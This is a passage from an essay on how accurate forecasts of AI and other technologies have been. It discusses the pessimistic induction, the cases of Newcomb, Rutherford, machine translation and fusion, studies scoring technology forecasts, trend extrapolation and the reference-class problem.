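AI Impacts estimates that such effects make forecasts decades too early, though this is more an expectation than a measurement. Even if the estimate is roughly right, a steady bias toward early dates would leave the forecasts useful after a correction, just as a clock that is always twenty minutes fast is useful to anyone who knows about the error. Forecasts become useless when the dates don't depend on the facts, so that people would have said "twenty years" whatever was happening in the laboratories.

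Forecasters also disagree with each other, so they can't all be right, but AI Impacts points out that the full range of their forecasts may still be informative. Experts can predict some things well. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, and chemists can predict how a reaction will turn out. AI looks like one of the harder things to predict, and AI Impacts guesses that forecasts about it are less reliable than many kinds of prediction but "still potentially fairly informative".

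Some of the disagreement is only about words. When the AI researcher Pei Wang was asked when machines would be roughly as good as humans, he took the question to be about machines that process information on roughly human principles, even if their abilities differed. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when AI could do around 80% of human jobs as well as people do. Some forecasters also name the year by which AI is more likely than not, while others name the year by which it is almost certain. Anyone who scores all these dates against one event will count some forecasts as failures when the forecasters would not agree.

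### Coffee, halibut and the choice of example

In 2024 the essayist Scott Alexander criticised a popular version of the argument from past error, which he called the "coffeepocalypse". A social media thread had suggested that worries about AI would end the same way as past worries about coffee, which turned out to be safe. The thread was about danger rather than dates, but the reasoning is the same: people were wrong about the future before, so these people are wrong now.

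Alexander compared arguing from a past groundless fear to saying that AI is a kind of fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. Everybody already knows that some past fears were groundless, so another example adds little. Anyone who looks for a groundless fear will find one whether such fears are common or rare, so the example has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A proper argument from the record would require counting the false alarms and comparing them with the dangers that people underestimated, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Alexander thought that nobody had done this and that it might be impossible.

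He also admitted to having liked an argument of the same form from his own side, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning against calling superintelligence impossible. Russell recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. Rutherford's failed denial is a single case, so it provides no stronger evidence than a single failed alarm does.

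Some of Alexander's readers defended a more modest version of the coffee argument. On one reading, it is about people's ability to predict rather than danger itself. If experts warn of disasters that never come and miss the ones that do, their warnings carry little information, and the dangers Alexander listed strengthen the point. This is a good argument for the middle row of the table, but it gives no reason to think that AI is safe or far away.

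Other readers wanted to use past alarms to set a starting estimate. They said that nearly every new technology has attracted dire warnings and most came to little, so anyone who has not yet studied AI should start with a low number and then look at the evidence. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes a similar argument from many cases instead of one. Palladium suspects a common social pattern because so many people have expected technology to destroy civilisation and the idea has spread in such similar ways. If a society produces such forecasts whatever the facts are, another one is not evidence of danger. Palladium still grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately.

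The reply that is hardest to dismiss concerns people who can't evaluate the arguments themselves. A layperson may hear one expert argue persuasively for a startling conclusion and another argue just as persuasively against it. A layperson who finds both convincing has learned that being convinced is a poor guide here, and can reasonably fall back on how often startling conclusions turn out to be true. But this still requires the count that Alexander found missing, and experts who can check the arguments should still do so.

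The coffee story may not be an example of a false alarm. The rulers in it feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people did organise in them before the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. It is worth checking what somebody predicted before counting a forecast as a failure, as with the machine that, according to *Life*, Minsky promised for the 1970s.

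### Failure comes before success too

When people start trying early enough, a first success always follows a run of failures. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, mentions that thinkers produced inadequate versions of the atomic theory for 2,000 years before anyone had a successful one. In 1823 the chemists Jean Louis Prevost and Jean Baptiste Dumas wrote that their failed attempts to isolate the colouring matter of blood (haemoglobin) gave them "almost the certainty" that nobody ever would. Forty years later other scientists had isolated and analysed it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* recounts.

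Prevost and Dumas had good evidence that their own methods did not work, and they mistook it for evidence about all methods. Many critics of AI have made the same mistake. Someone who in 1957 expected human-level AI in 2040 and someone who thought it would never arrive would both have predicted that Simon's deadline would pass without it. The missed deadline was evidence against forecasts that AI would arrive by then, but it gave no reason to favor either of these two views over the other.

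Perpetual motion is the usual example of a goal that people have pursued for centuries and will never reach. Every machine proposed to run for ever and do useful work without fuel has failed, but the main reason to expect the next one to fail is the law of conservation of energy, under which a machine can't give out more energy than it takes in. Someone who knows the law can reject a new design without having heard of the old ones. No known law forbids a machine from being intelligent, and human brains show that matter can be. A run of failures in AI therefore can't make future failure as certain as it is for perpetual motion. But the lack of a prohibition doesn't show when or whether AI will be achieved, since plenty of things that physics allows have never been built.

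Some warnings and forecasts also claimed too little to be proved wrong. In a follow-up essay, *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander imagines a patient who insists on taking an experimental drug. The doctor says that nobody knows whether 100 mg is safe, and the patient takes it without harm. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had never said that any particular dose would kill him, so the earlier warnings were not failed predictions.

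How much a failed forecast should count therefore depends on how confident the forecaster was. Alexander compares two theories about weapons shipments to Ukraine. Under the first, each new type of weapon carries a 2% chance that Russia launches a tactical nuclear weapon, and under the second the chance is zero. Someone who starts out thinking the theories equally likely, and then sees three new types of weapon arrive without a launch, should still give the first theory a 48.5% chance of being right. If the first theory's figure had been 90% instead of 2%, the same evidence would have cut its chance of being right to about 0.1%.

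On this scoring, McCarthy's "five to five hundred years" has lost almost nothing, while Simon's unhedged forecast of ten years lost nearly everything when it expired in 1967. Alexander's defence of early warnings is therefore little help to the best-known AI forecasters, who mostly did not hedge. The drug example also depends on the assumption that some dose must be toxic and that the risk rises with each increase. Alexander thinks AI is similar, because it has to become powerful at some level of technology. The example won't persuade someone who believes that current methods lead to a dead end, because they would not accept that the chance of powerful AI rises every year.

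For cases where the risk does not increase, *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives advice consistent with the table above. If a pundit persuades a listener to raise an estimate and then discredits herself, the listener should return to the original estimate but not go below it.

### The same argument about scientific theories

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether the failure of past theories should undermine theories that look good now. Fahrbach's *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science* describes scientific realism as the view that current, empirically successful theories are probably approximately true. Laudan answered realists with a list of past theories that had also been successful. Astronomers once explained the heavens with crystalline spheres, chemists explained burning with a substance called phlogiston, and physicists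 explained heat with a fluid called caloric and light with waves in an ether. Scientists now think none of these things exist. Laudan suggested that one could find half a dozen such theories for every successful past theory about things that do exist.

Philosophers call the resulting argument the pessimistic induction: most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so today's successful theories probably will too. Lipton, in *Tracking Track Records*, calls it the disaster argument. Laudan used neither name. He argued against the idea that a theory's success is good evidence of its truth, and Norton notes in *Small-r realism* (2026) that Laudan did not present his case as an induction over history.

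The main reply is that the induction ignores the evidence for present theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if the record settles the matter in advance, there is no point in looking for evidence. Norton asks whether a modern chemist should give up the oxygen theory of combustion because phlogiston was once briefly celebrated. He gives past failures only a secondary role, as a reason to weigh the evidence for a present theory cautiously.

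The reply also applies to AI, but less strongly. It would be silly to judge a forecast made in 2026 as if computers could still do only what they did in 1957. But a chemist can test the oxygen theory today, whereas nobody can test a predicted date for AGI until that date arrives. Experiments show what present systems can do. To predict a date, a forecaster must also judge how much is still missing, and earlier forecasters misjudged this.

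Laudan's examples raise the problem of selection again, because he was looking for successful theories that had later failed. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi instead drew forty theories at random from an inventory of past science, and Norton reports that scientists had abandoned only 15% of them. Norton doubts that a simple percentage from the past can establish that present theories are likely to last or likely to fail, since sciences and their methods differ so much. Still, 15% is far below six in seven. The AI forecasts that people like to quote differ in a similar way from the answers Michie got from 67 computer scientists.

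In *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Magnus and Callender (2004) find a deeper gap in the argument. They imagine a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test that always detects it but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. Of a thousand people tested, about 51 will test positive, but only one of them will be ill. Nearly all the positive results are wrong, even though the test is good, because the disease is rare. In the same way, we can't tell from the record alone whether most successful theories of the past were false because success is a poor sign of truth, or because nearly all theories then were false and even a good sign picked out mostly false ones.

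AI forecasts have the same gap. From 1957 to 1990, AI was always more than twenty years away, so anyone who predicted it within twenty years was wrong, even if they were skilled at judging such things. Not every philosopher accepts this diagnosis for science. Saatsi (2005), in *Pessimistic induction and two fallacies*, rebuts two arguments that the induction is fallacious, one of them by Peter Lewis, on whose work Magnus and Callender drew. He thinks such critics overlook the induction's purpose, and that realists have to attack its premises instead.

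A more careful version of the pessimistic induction survives most of these objections. The philosopher Kyle Stanford, whom Norton quotes, stresses that past theories failed even though they had the same impressive virtues as present ones. The problem, in this version, is that people in the past also had evidence and found it convincing. William Newton-Smith, another philosopher of science, asked, "For what is so special about the present?" He answered that newer theories predict better and so are probably closer to the truth.

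The strongest cautious argument about AI is of this kind. If forecasters felt sure of their reasons when AI was seventy years away or more, then feeling sure is weak evidence that it is near now. Accepting this doesn't require ignoring new evidence or believing that AI is impossible. Simon had working programs to point to in 1957, and Kahneman's team had two finished chapters. Simon's programs did what he said they did, and he still stood by his reasons four decades later, but he had misjudged how much remained to be done.

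## How accurate have forecasts of other technologies been?

Nobody has built a human-level AI, so the record of AI forecasts can't show whether the effort will succeed. Engineers in other fields have built things that experts thought hopeless, and have failed to finish others that looked nearly done. We can compare the forecasts for those technologies with what happened, and see how well the people who struggled with them judged the time remaining.

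### Flight

Simon Newcomb, an astronomer and mathematician, was one of the most respected scientists in the United States when *McClure's* magazine published his article *Is the Airship Coming?* in September 1901. He argued mainly from geometry. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice the weight. Newcomb concluded that the first successful flyer would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought an inventor would need to discover a new metal or a new force to carry a man.

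Newcomb's geometry is right, but his conclusion doesn't follow. A wing's lift grows with the square of its speed, so a machine with every dimension doubled can stay up by flying about 1.4 times as fast, if its engine is strong enough. Newcomb also pictured the wing as a stiff metal sheet, whereas the Wright brothers stretched cloth over a wooden frame and braced it with wire. He also left out Samuel Langley's 1896 experiment, which had already gone beyond his limit. Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown an unmanned steam-powered model weighing about 11 kilograms for roughly a kilometre.

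Newcomb also argued from an outside view. He thought people were wrong to infer from past wonders that nothing is impossible when they were discussing "a wonder long sought and never found". Mathematicians had tried for thousands of years to square the circle before proving that it could not be done, whereas nobody a century earlier would have imagined the railway or the telephone. Newcomb placed flight in the class of goals that people had long pursued without success, where many people now place AI. This class was a poor guide to flight, which the Wrights achieved a little over two years later. It mixed logically impossible goals with merely difficult ones, and Newcomb himself granted that a model bird with the weight and wing motion of a real one would fly.

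He returned to the subject in the *Independent* on 22 October 1903, asking how the pilot of an aeroplane could ever stop, since the machine would fall as soon as it slowed down (passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, 2024). But glider pilots had been landing safely for years. The Wrights made their first powered flight eight weeks after the article appeared.

Newcomb hedged his forecast. According to Todayinsci, a collection of science quotations, he wrote in the same article that the twentieth century would quite likely find the natural forces to carry people between continents faster than a bird. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes him as ruling out long flights only with "known substances, known forms of machines, and known forms of force". So he denied that known methods could reach the goal, without claiming that flight was impossible.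 Even this narrower claim was wrong, because the Wrights used wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, all of which existed in 1901. They added knowledge of how to shape a wing and how to steer.

Wilbur Wright was hardly more hopeful than Newcomb at the time. In Todayinsci's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, he confesses that he told his brother Orville in 1901 "that man would not fly for fifty years". A year earlier he had written to the engineer Octave Chanute that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". The two remarks are consistent, since he thought flight was possible but a long way off.

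He had reason to be gloomy. The brothers' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables, and it sometimes turned the wrong way when they tried to steer it. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested around two hundred wing shapes and worked out better figures. Their 1902 glider flew well after they gave it a movable rudder. On 17 December 1903 the best of their four powered flights lasted 59 seconds, and by October 1905 they could stay up for half an hour, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*.

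Wilbur Wright's discouragement in 1901 is a fair test of Perlis's joke about a year spent in AI. It accurately reflected how badly his wings worked, but it was a very poor guide to how long success would take, because he couldn't know that a few months of measurement would remove the main obstacle. The difficulty people feel in their work is much better evidence of how good their current methods are than of how far off success is.

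Discouragement doesn't show that success is near, either. Wilbur told the story after he had become famous, and people repeat it because he succeeded. Many other builders of flying machines were also discouraged, and most never flew.

### Atomic power

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, made the best-known mistaken dismissal in physics. At the British Association's meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, he reviewed 25 years of work on transforming atoms. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature* signed A. F., includes his warning to people who hoped to get power this way: "such expectations are the merest moonshine."

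The Backreaction physics blog post *Advent calendar 23* (2011) defends Rutherford's remark as reasonable in context. Rutherford was discussing experiments in which an accelerator fired protons at nuclei. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so few protons reach a nucleus, and the accelerator uses far more energy than the resulting reactions release. In a Web of Stories interview, the physicist Edward Teller remembered Rutherford spending at least twenty minutes on how hard it is to bring nuclei close together.

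How wrong he was depends on his exact words, and accounts of them differ. In one version, he spoke only of "the means at present at our disposal" and of present knowledge, and to that extent he was right. In another, he said that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercially valuable scale, which was false.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany for London, read about the speech in a newspaper. He later recalled seeing a way past the obstacle while waiting at a traffic light. A neutron has no charge, so nuclei don't repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could split two more nuclei and release four neutrons, and so on. A large enough lump of such an element would keep the reaction going by itself. Physicists had discovered the neutron only the year before, and the *Nature* report of Rutherford's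 speech even predicted that it would prove "a very powerful weapon of research".

Szilard worked out what a chain reaction would need, but he didn't know which element would do. Stuart Russell therefore overstates the achievement when he says that Szilard worked out how to make a chain reaction within a day of Rutherford's dismissal. Szilard's first candidate, beryllium, was a mistake based on a wrong published figure for the mass of helium. The physicists he approached showed little enthusiasm. He applied for a patent in 1934, but chemists in Berlin did not find that neutrons split uranium until the end of 1938. A team in Chicago that included Szilard ran the first chain reaction in December 1942, and nuclear power stations began supplying electricity in the 1950s.

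Rutherford knew more about nuclei than almost anyone of his time, and Newcomb was a fine mathematician. Both mistook an obstacle to one method for an obstacle to the goal, as the chemists Prevost and Dumas had done with haemoglobin. Expertise may even encourage this mistake, because experts know existing methods best.

### Translation in five years, fusion in twenty

Optimists have made the opposite error. On 7 January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. The program had 250 words and six grammar rules, and the team had chosen the sixty or so sentences to suit it. Léon Dostert, the linguist who led the Georgetown side, said that machine translation in important fields might be achieved in five years, or perhaps three.

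In 1966, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) told the US government that useful machine translation was not imminent. Its chairman was John Pierce, who had asked Minsky in 1961 how long he would have to wait to settle his bets. ALPAC found that machines translated more slowly and less accurately than people, at about twice the cost.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of the field whom MIT had hired in 1951 to work on machine translation full-time, had gone further. He argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable. His example was "The box was in the pen", said of a child's toy box. A human reader knows that the box won't fit in a writing pen, so the pen must be a playpen. A computer would need an encyclopedia's worth of such knowledge, and Bar-Hillel thought the idea of supplying it was fanciful.

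ALPAC was right about the next few years. Bar-Hillel had learned a great deal from years of work about programs built from dictionaries and rules of grammar, and he correctly identified the knowledge they lacked. But engineers later trained systems on huge collections of text, and the systems picked up much of that knowledge from it. Free translation reached the web in 1997, when it was often comically bad, and became good enough for everyday use over the following two decades. Today's language models handle Bar-Hillel's sentence easily. Someone who had read both ALPAC and Bar-Hillel in 1966 would have been right to expect a long wait, but not permanent failure.

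Fusion power has taken even longer. Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, as the Sun does, and a reactor has to hold the fuel together at enormous temperatures. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades, but in 1975 no fusion reactor produced useful power.

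American fusion planners were more careful in 1976. They drew up several schedules that depended on the budget. With the greatest effort they could usefully make, a demonstration power plant would run in about 1990. With a moderate effort it would take until 2005, and at the lowest level of funding it would never run. Actual spending later fell below the lowest level. The lack of a plant in 1990 is therefore weak evidence about the planners' technical judgment, because the funding they had specified for that date never came. People who count failed forecasts often leave out such conditions.

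In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy by hitting a fuel pellet with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. This was a milestone, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, was originally due to start operating in 2016. In 2024 its managers postponed its main experiments, which will use the fuel a power plant would use, to 2039. Private companies promise electricity sooner, but as of December 2026 no fusion plant supplies power to a grid.

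Bhabha had strong grounds for thinking fusion power possible, since the Sun runs on fusion and the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but neither fact helped him predict when it would be achieved. Similarly, the existence of brains gives people a reason to think AI is possible without telling them how long it will take to build.

### What the famous cases leave out

It is easy to find more examples of forecasts that were too optimistic and of forecasts that were too cautious. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, an essay by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, accepts the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but adds that computers and mobile phones surprised even some of the people who developed them.

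In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found that most arguments on the subject consist of such examples. People who trust long-range forecasts and people who don't both choose their examples by whether the forecast came true, so their lists have the same weakness as the coffee story.

People remember Newcomb's dismissal of aeroplanes because the Wrights flew, but hardly anyone quotes a correct dismissal from the same article. He made fun of a government expedition to Texas that had tried to bring down rain by bombarding the sky with dynamite, and said it made no more sense than trying to raise the tide in New York Harbor with explosives.

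### Counting hits and misses

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared many predictions by Americans of that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts on a particular technology did no better at predicting it than anyone else, and general technical knowledge helped only a little, if at all. Forecasts that things would stay the same were about as accurate as forecasts of change, which counts against the view that doubting change is always the safer bet.

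In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts independently rate each forecast, using a method described by Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. The ratings ran from 1 ("Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true) through 2 ("Okay") and 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed.

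That was a strict standard. A forecast failed even if seven judges said "Okay" and only one said "Not Yet", which gave an average of 2.125. Even so, Kahn and Wiener look very overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. They also listed "less likely" innovations separately and gave some of them odds of up to five to one in favor, which suggests that they thought everything on the main list had a more than 83% chance.

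Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, against less than half in all other fields. Some of the best-rated forecasts were the widespread use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Among the worst were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright's explanation is that computing and communication equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could follow the trend, which they could not do for hibernation.

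Kahn and Wiener's success in forecasting computing may not extend to AGI, even though AI runs on computers. Their successful forecasts were about wider and cheaper use of machines that already existed in some form. A forecast of AGI is about a machine that no one has made, and in that respect it has more in common with the forecast of hibernation.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested dates more directly, on about 300 forecasts. It counted a forecast as a success if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast period. By this rule, Simon's ten-year forecast of a computer chess champion, made in 1957, would have succeeded if the event had happened between 1964 and 1970, and Wilbur Wright's fifty-year forecast would have allowed any date from 1936 to 1966. About 38 or 39% of forecasts for up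 to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for longer periods.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts based on quantitative methods were the most accurate overall, but that expert forecasts had the largest share of predicted events that eventually happened. They infer that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. If this holds for AI, researchers' broad agreement that AGI is coming deserves more trust than the dates they give for it. But the comparison does not rule out that experts did better on this measure because they chose easier events to predict.

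The other result is that forecasts were as likely to give a date that was too late as one that was too early. This should surprise people who think technologists always promise too much, too soon. However, the even split probably understates optimism, because a timing error can be measured only once the event has happened. A forecast of household fusion reactors by 2000, for example, would count as a failure but would not appear among the early or late dates.

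Open Philanthropy paid for a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more, including some about population, energy and the economy. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and could determine the outcomes of 435. Forecasts based on trends again beat expert opinion, and errors were again evenly split between the two directions. Forecasts for more than twenty years were no less accurate than forecasts for ten. This is consistent with the earlier drop in accuracy, because this sample had no short forecasts to compare with, and the margin of error allowed was a percentage of the forecast's length, so a thirty-year forecast could be off by nine years either way and still count as correct.

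The most favorable result comes from Kott and Perconti (2018), two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* collected 81 forecasts that five authors had made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020. One of the five sources was an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and their 637 assessments averaged 0.76. Forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65, much the same pattern as Albright had found.

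The methods explain much of the distance between 76% and 14%:

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of "Okay" or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, for various dates | Event within 30% of the forecast period either side of the date | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
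| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | Tested, on sale or in experimental use anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Kott and Perconti asked only whether a technology existed by 2020, so a forecast counted as correct even if the technology arrived fifteen years early. Fye and colleagues would have counted that forecast as a miss. Kott and Perconti also gave credit for a working system that nobody had bought in quantity. When they asked instead whether a forecast had identified a promising line of research, even if the system didn't exist yet, the score rose to 89%. Most of the AI forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s would also pass that test.

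None of these studies counts the technologies that forecasters failed to mention, so their hit rates don't measure how often unforeseen technologies appear. Kott and Perconti call this omission a profound limitation, since an army can suffer as badly from a weapon it did not foresee as from one it expected that never came.

Muehlhauser studied this research to decide how far his organisation should rely on long-range forecasts, but concluded that he could learn little from it. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and he asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that could beat people at chess. Others are precise, such as a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000, and the true figure was about 370. But forecasters rarely said how confident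 they were, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Having half of their forecasts come true is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence, but a bad one for someone who claimed 90%.

Muehlhauser also points out that nobody knows how hard the forecasts were to get right. A forecaster can get a high score by predicting only obvious things, and the studies seldom compare the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as a poll of educated people at the time. Mullins found that every forecasting method did better than an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by how her study and the earlier one modelled that guess.

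The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts precise questions about world politics and recording their probabilities. When he reported his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones could be checked. He and his colleagues published results for these longer periods in 2023. Specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. So expertise can help with some forecasts over 25 years.

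Measured accuracy also depends heavily on who does the scoring. The futurist Andy Hines writes on his blog, Andy Hinesight, that he and his colleagues were about 67% accurate, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed to have been exactly right 78% of the time. Hines says he found it sobering to reread Albright's study.

In 2022, two writers assessed how accurate futurists had been and reached different conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had often heard that long-range predictions are worthless, so he commissioned a scoring of old ones by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He judged futurists' record "fine", meaning mixed but far from useless. The software engineer Dan Luu then graded several well-known futurists and found that most were very rarely right. He put Kurzweil's accuracy below 10%. He also thought the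 scoring Karnofsky relied on gave too much credit for vague or easy predictions.

Luu's stricter approach is more useful to someone who needs to act on a forecast, because a prediction that could mean several things is little help in planning. But his sample consists of people who became famous for bold predictions, and they may be less accurate than quieter forecasters. The same may be true of the people who made the famous forecasts in AI's early years.

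### Following the trend

Quantitative methods did best in these comparisons, and the simplest of them is trend extrapolation, which assumes that a measured rate of change will continue. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested it on the costs of 53 technologies in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They used a general form of Moore's law, the observation that computing gets cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year:

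log(cost next year) = log(cost this year) + average yearly change + random shock

Farmer and Lafond then made forecasts as if from many points in the past, using only the data available at each point, and compared them with what followed. They wanted to predict how large the errors would be as well as the most likely cost. If a forecaster has *m* years of past changes and looks *τ* years ahead, the variance of the error grows roughly in proportion to *τ* + *τ*²/*m*. The first term comes from accumulated random shocks, and the second from errors in estimating the trend. With ten years of data, the typical error is about four times as large for a forecast ten years ahead as for one year ahead. The formula matched the actual errors well across very different technologies, so a forecaster can attach a realistic margin of error to a trend.

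Solar power shows how much better a trend can do than expert models. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from the large models that researchers use to plan energy and climate policy. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year and never exceeded 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projection would have made a system about a quarter cheaper, while the actual decline made it about 80% cheaper.

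The cost of solar had been falling quickly for decades, and these experts had the data. Many of their models included a cost floor, and manufacturers cut costs below several of those floors. The modellers knew a lot about the obstacles and gave them too much weight, as Newcomb had done. The outside view, based on solar's own past, was more optimistic. It can therefore correct too much caution, although people usually bring it up to temper enthusiasm.

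Trends do break. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California reviewed decades of long-term forecasts of American energy use. Berkeley Lab's *EETD energy forecasting* reports that many of the major forecasts overestimated energy use in 2000. The forecasters had allowed too little for surprises. Farmer and Lafond could also study only technologies with a long run of recorded costs, which leaves out inventions that failed before anyone had a product to price.

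A trend can also continue without reaching the goal people care about. From the late 1960s to the 1990s, fusion researchers improved their main measure of progress by a factor of thousands, about as fast as chipmakers improved their chips. This measure combines the fuel's density, its temperature and how long a reactor holds its heat. Someone who extrapolated the curve in 1980 could have predicted the experiments of the 1990s quite well and still have been wrong about when fusion would supply electricity, because a power station also needs walls that survive years of neutron bombardment, a way to make more fuel, and someone willing to pay for it.

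## Which past cases should AI be compared with?

Solar power and fusion both followed a measured trend for decades, but solar power became cheap and fusion still supplies no electricity. A forecaster using the past to learn about AI has to decide which of them AI resembles, if either. Seymour Fox could compare Kahneman's team with other curriculum teams, but AI has only a little in common with each of many past projects.

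Every event belongs to many classes, and an outcome can have a different base rate in each, so the forecast depends on which class the forecaster picks. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

### An English patient in Madeira

The English logician John Venn gave a classic account of the problem in the nineteenth century. He imagined John Smith, a thirty-year-old man who lives in India and has cancer, and asked how likely Smith was to live another year. In Venn's made-up figures, 98 in 100 men of thirty survive the year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer do. All three figures can be correct, and Smith belongs to all three groups.

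Venn thought the difficulty was mild when one class contains the other, as the class of all men contains Englishmen. The members of a narrower class resemble John Smith more closely, but there are fewer of them, so a forecaster should stop narrowing when the numbers get too small to trust.

The difficulty is worse when the classes overlap without one containing the other. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so the two figures support opposite predictions for him. Venn said that in practice people would use the figure for tuberculosis, because the state of a man's lungs probably affects his health more than his birthplace does. But that judgment about causes doesn't come from the two figures. The proper remedy is to collect figures on English people with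 tuberculosis.

AI presents much the same problem as the example of the Englishman. Kahn and Wiener forecast well when the subject was computers and badly when it was something unlike anything in existence. AGI would belong to both groups, and nobody has statistics on forecasts about things that belong to both.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Life insurers do roughly this when they use figures for 50-year-old male smokers, since they have none for 50-year-old male smokers who play the cello. For AGI, the narrowest class is attempts to build AGI, none of which has finished, so the forecaster has to widen it to include other computer technologies, other goals that scientists have pursued, or other upheavals in the economy. None of these wider classes contains the others, so Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine which one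 to use.

Many philosophers have treated the reference class problem as a fault of frequentism, the view that a probability is the frequency of an outcome in a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that rival accounts of probability face versions of it as well. If a probability is the share of equally possible cases, it depends on how we divide up the cases. If it is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion, it depends on which evidence we include. If it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, it depends on which features we use to define the set-up.

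The remaining account treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. A version that accepts any consistent set of beliefs avoids the reference class problem, but Hájek objects that it doesn't make clear why anyone should act on the resulting numbers. The problem returns if beliefs must also fit known frequencies. So calling a 40% chance of AGI a personal opinion doesn't solve the problem. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly concludes that the hard part is working out which objective considerations should constrain a person's degree of belief.

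Hájek thinks part of the puzzle disappears once people accept that every probability is relative to some condition. John Smith has one chance of survival given that he is thirty and another given that he has cancer, and there is no need to ask which is his "real" chance. But Hájek concedes that someone who has to act still needs to know which probability to use.

Large numbers of predictions make the reference class problem easier. If two statistical models give different risks for thousands of patients, researchers can wait for the outcomes and correct whichever model was further off. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that such methods can shrink the problem across many predictions but can't solve it for an individual case. This limit applies to forecasts of the first AGI, because its arrival is an individual case.

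### Broken promises and prophecies

Sceptics most often compare new AI forecasts with past ones, as Dreyfus did in 1965. These are the closest cases in subject matter, and they give readers reason to distrust early dates. But they provide much less evidence than their number suggests. If fifty people forecast AGI by 2000 and it doesn't arrive by then, that one fact makes all fifty wrong. Each of Fox's curriculum teams, by contrast, was a separate attempt that could have ended differently. The AI forecasts are more like fifty estimates of when one late textbook will be finished. They show how forecasters tend to err, but give little idea of how long such a project takes.

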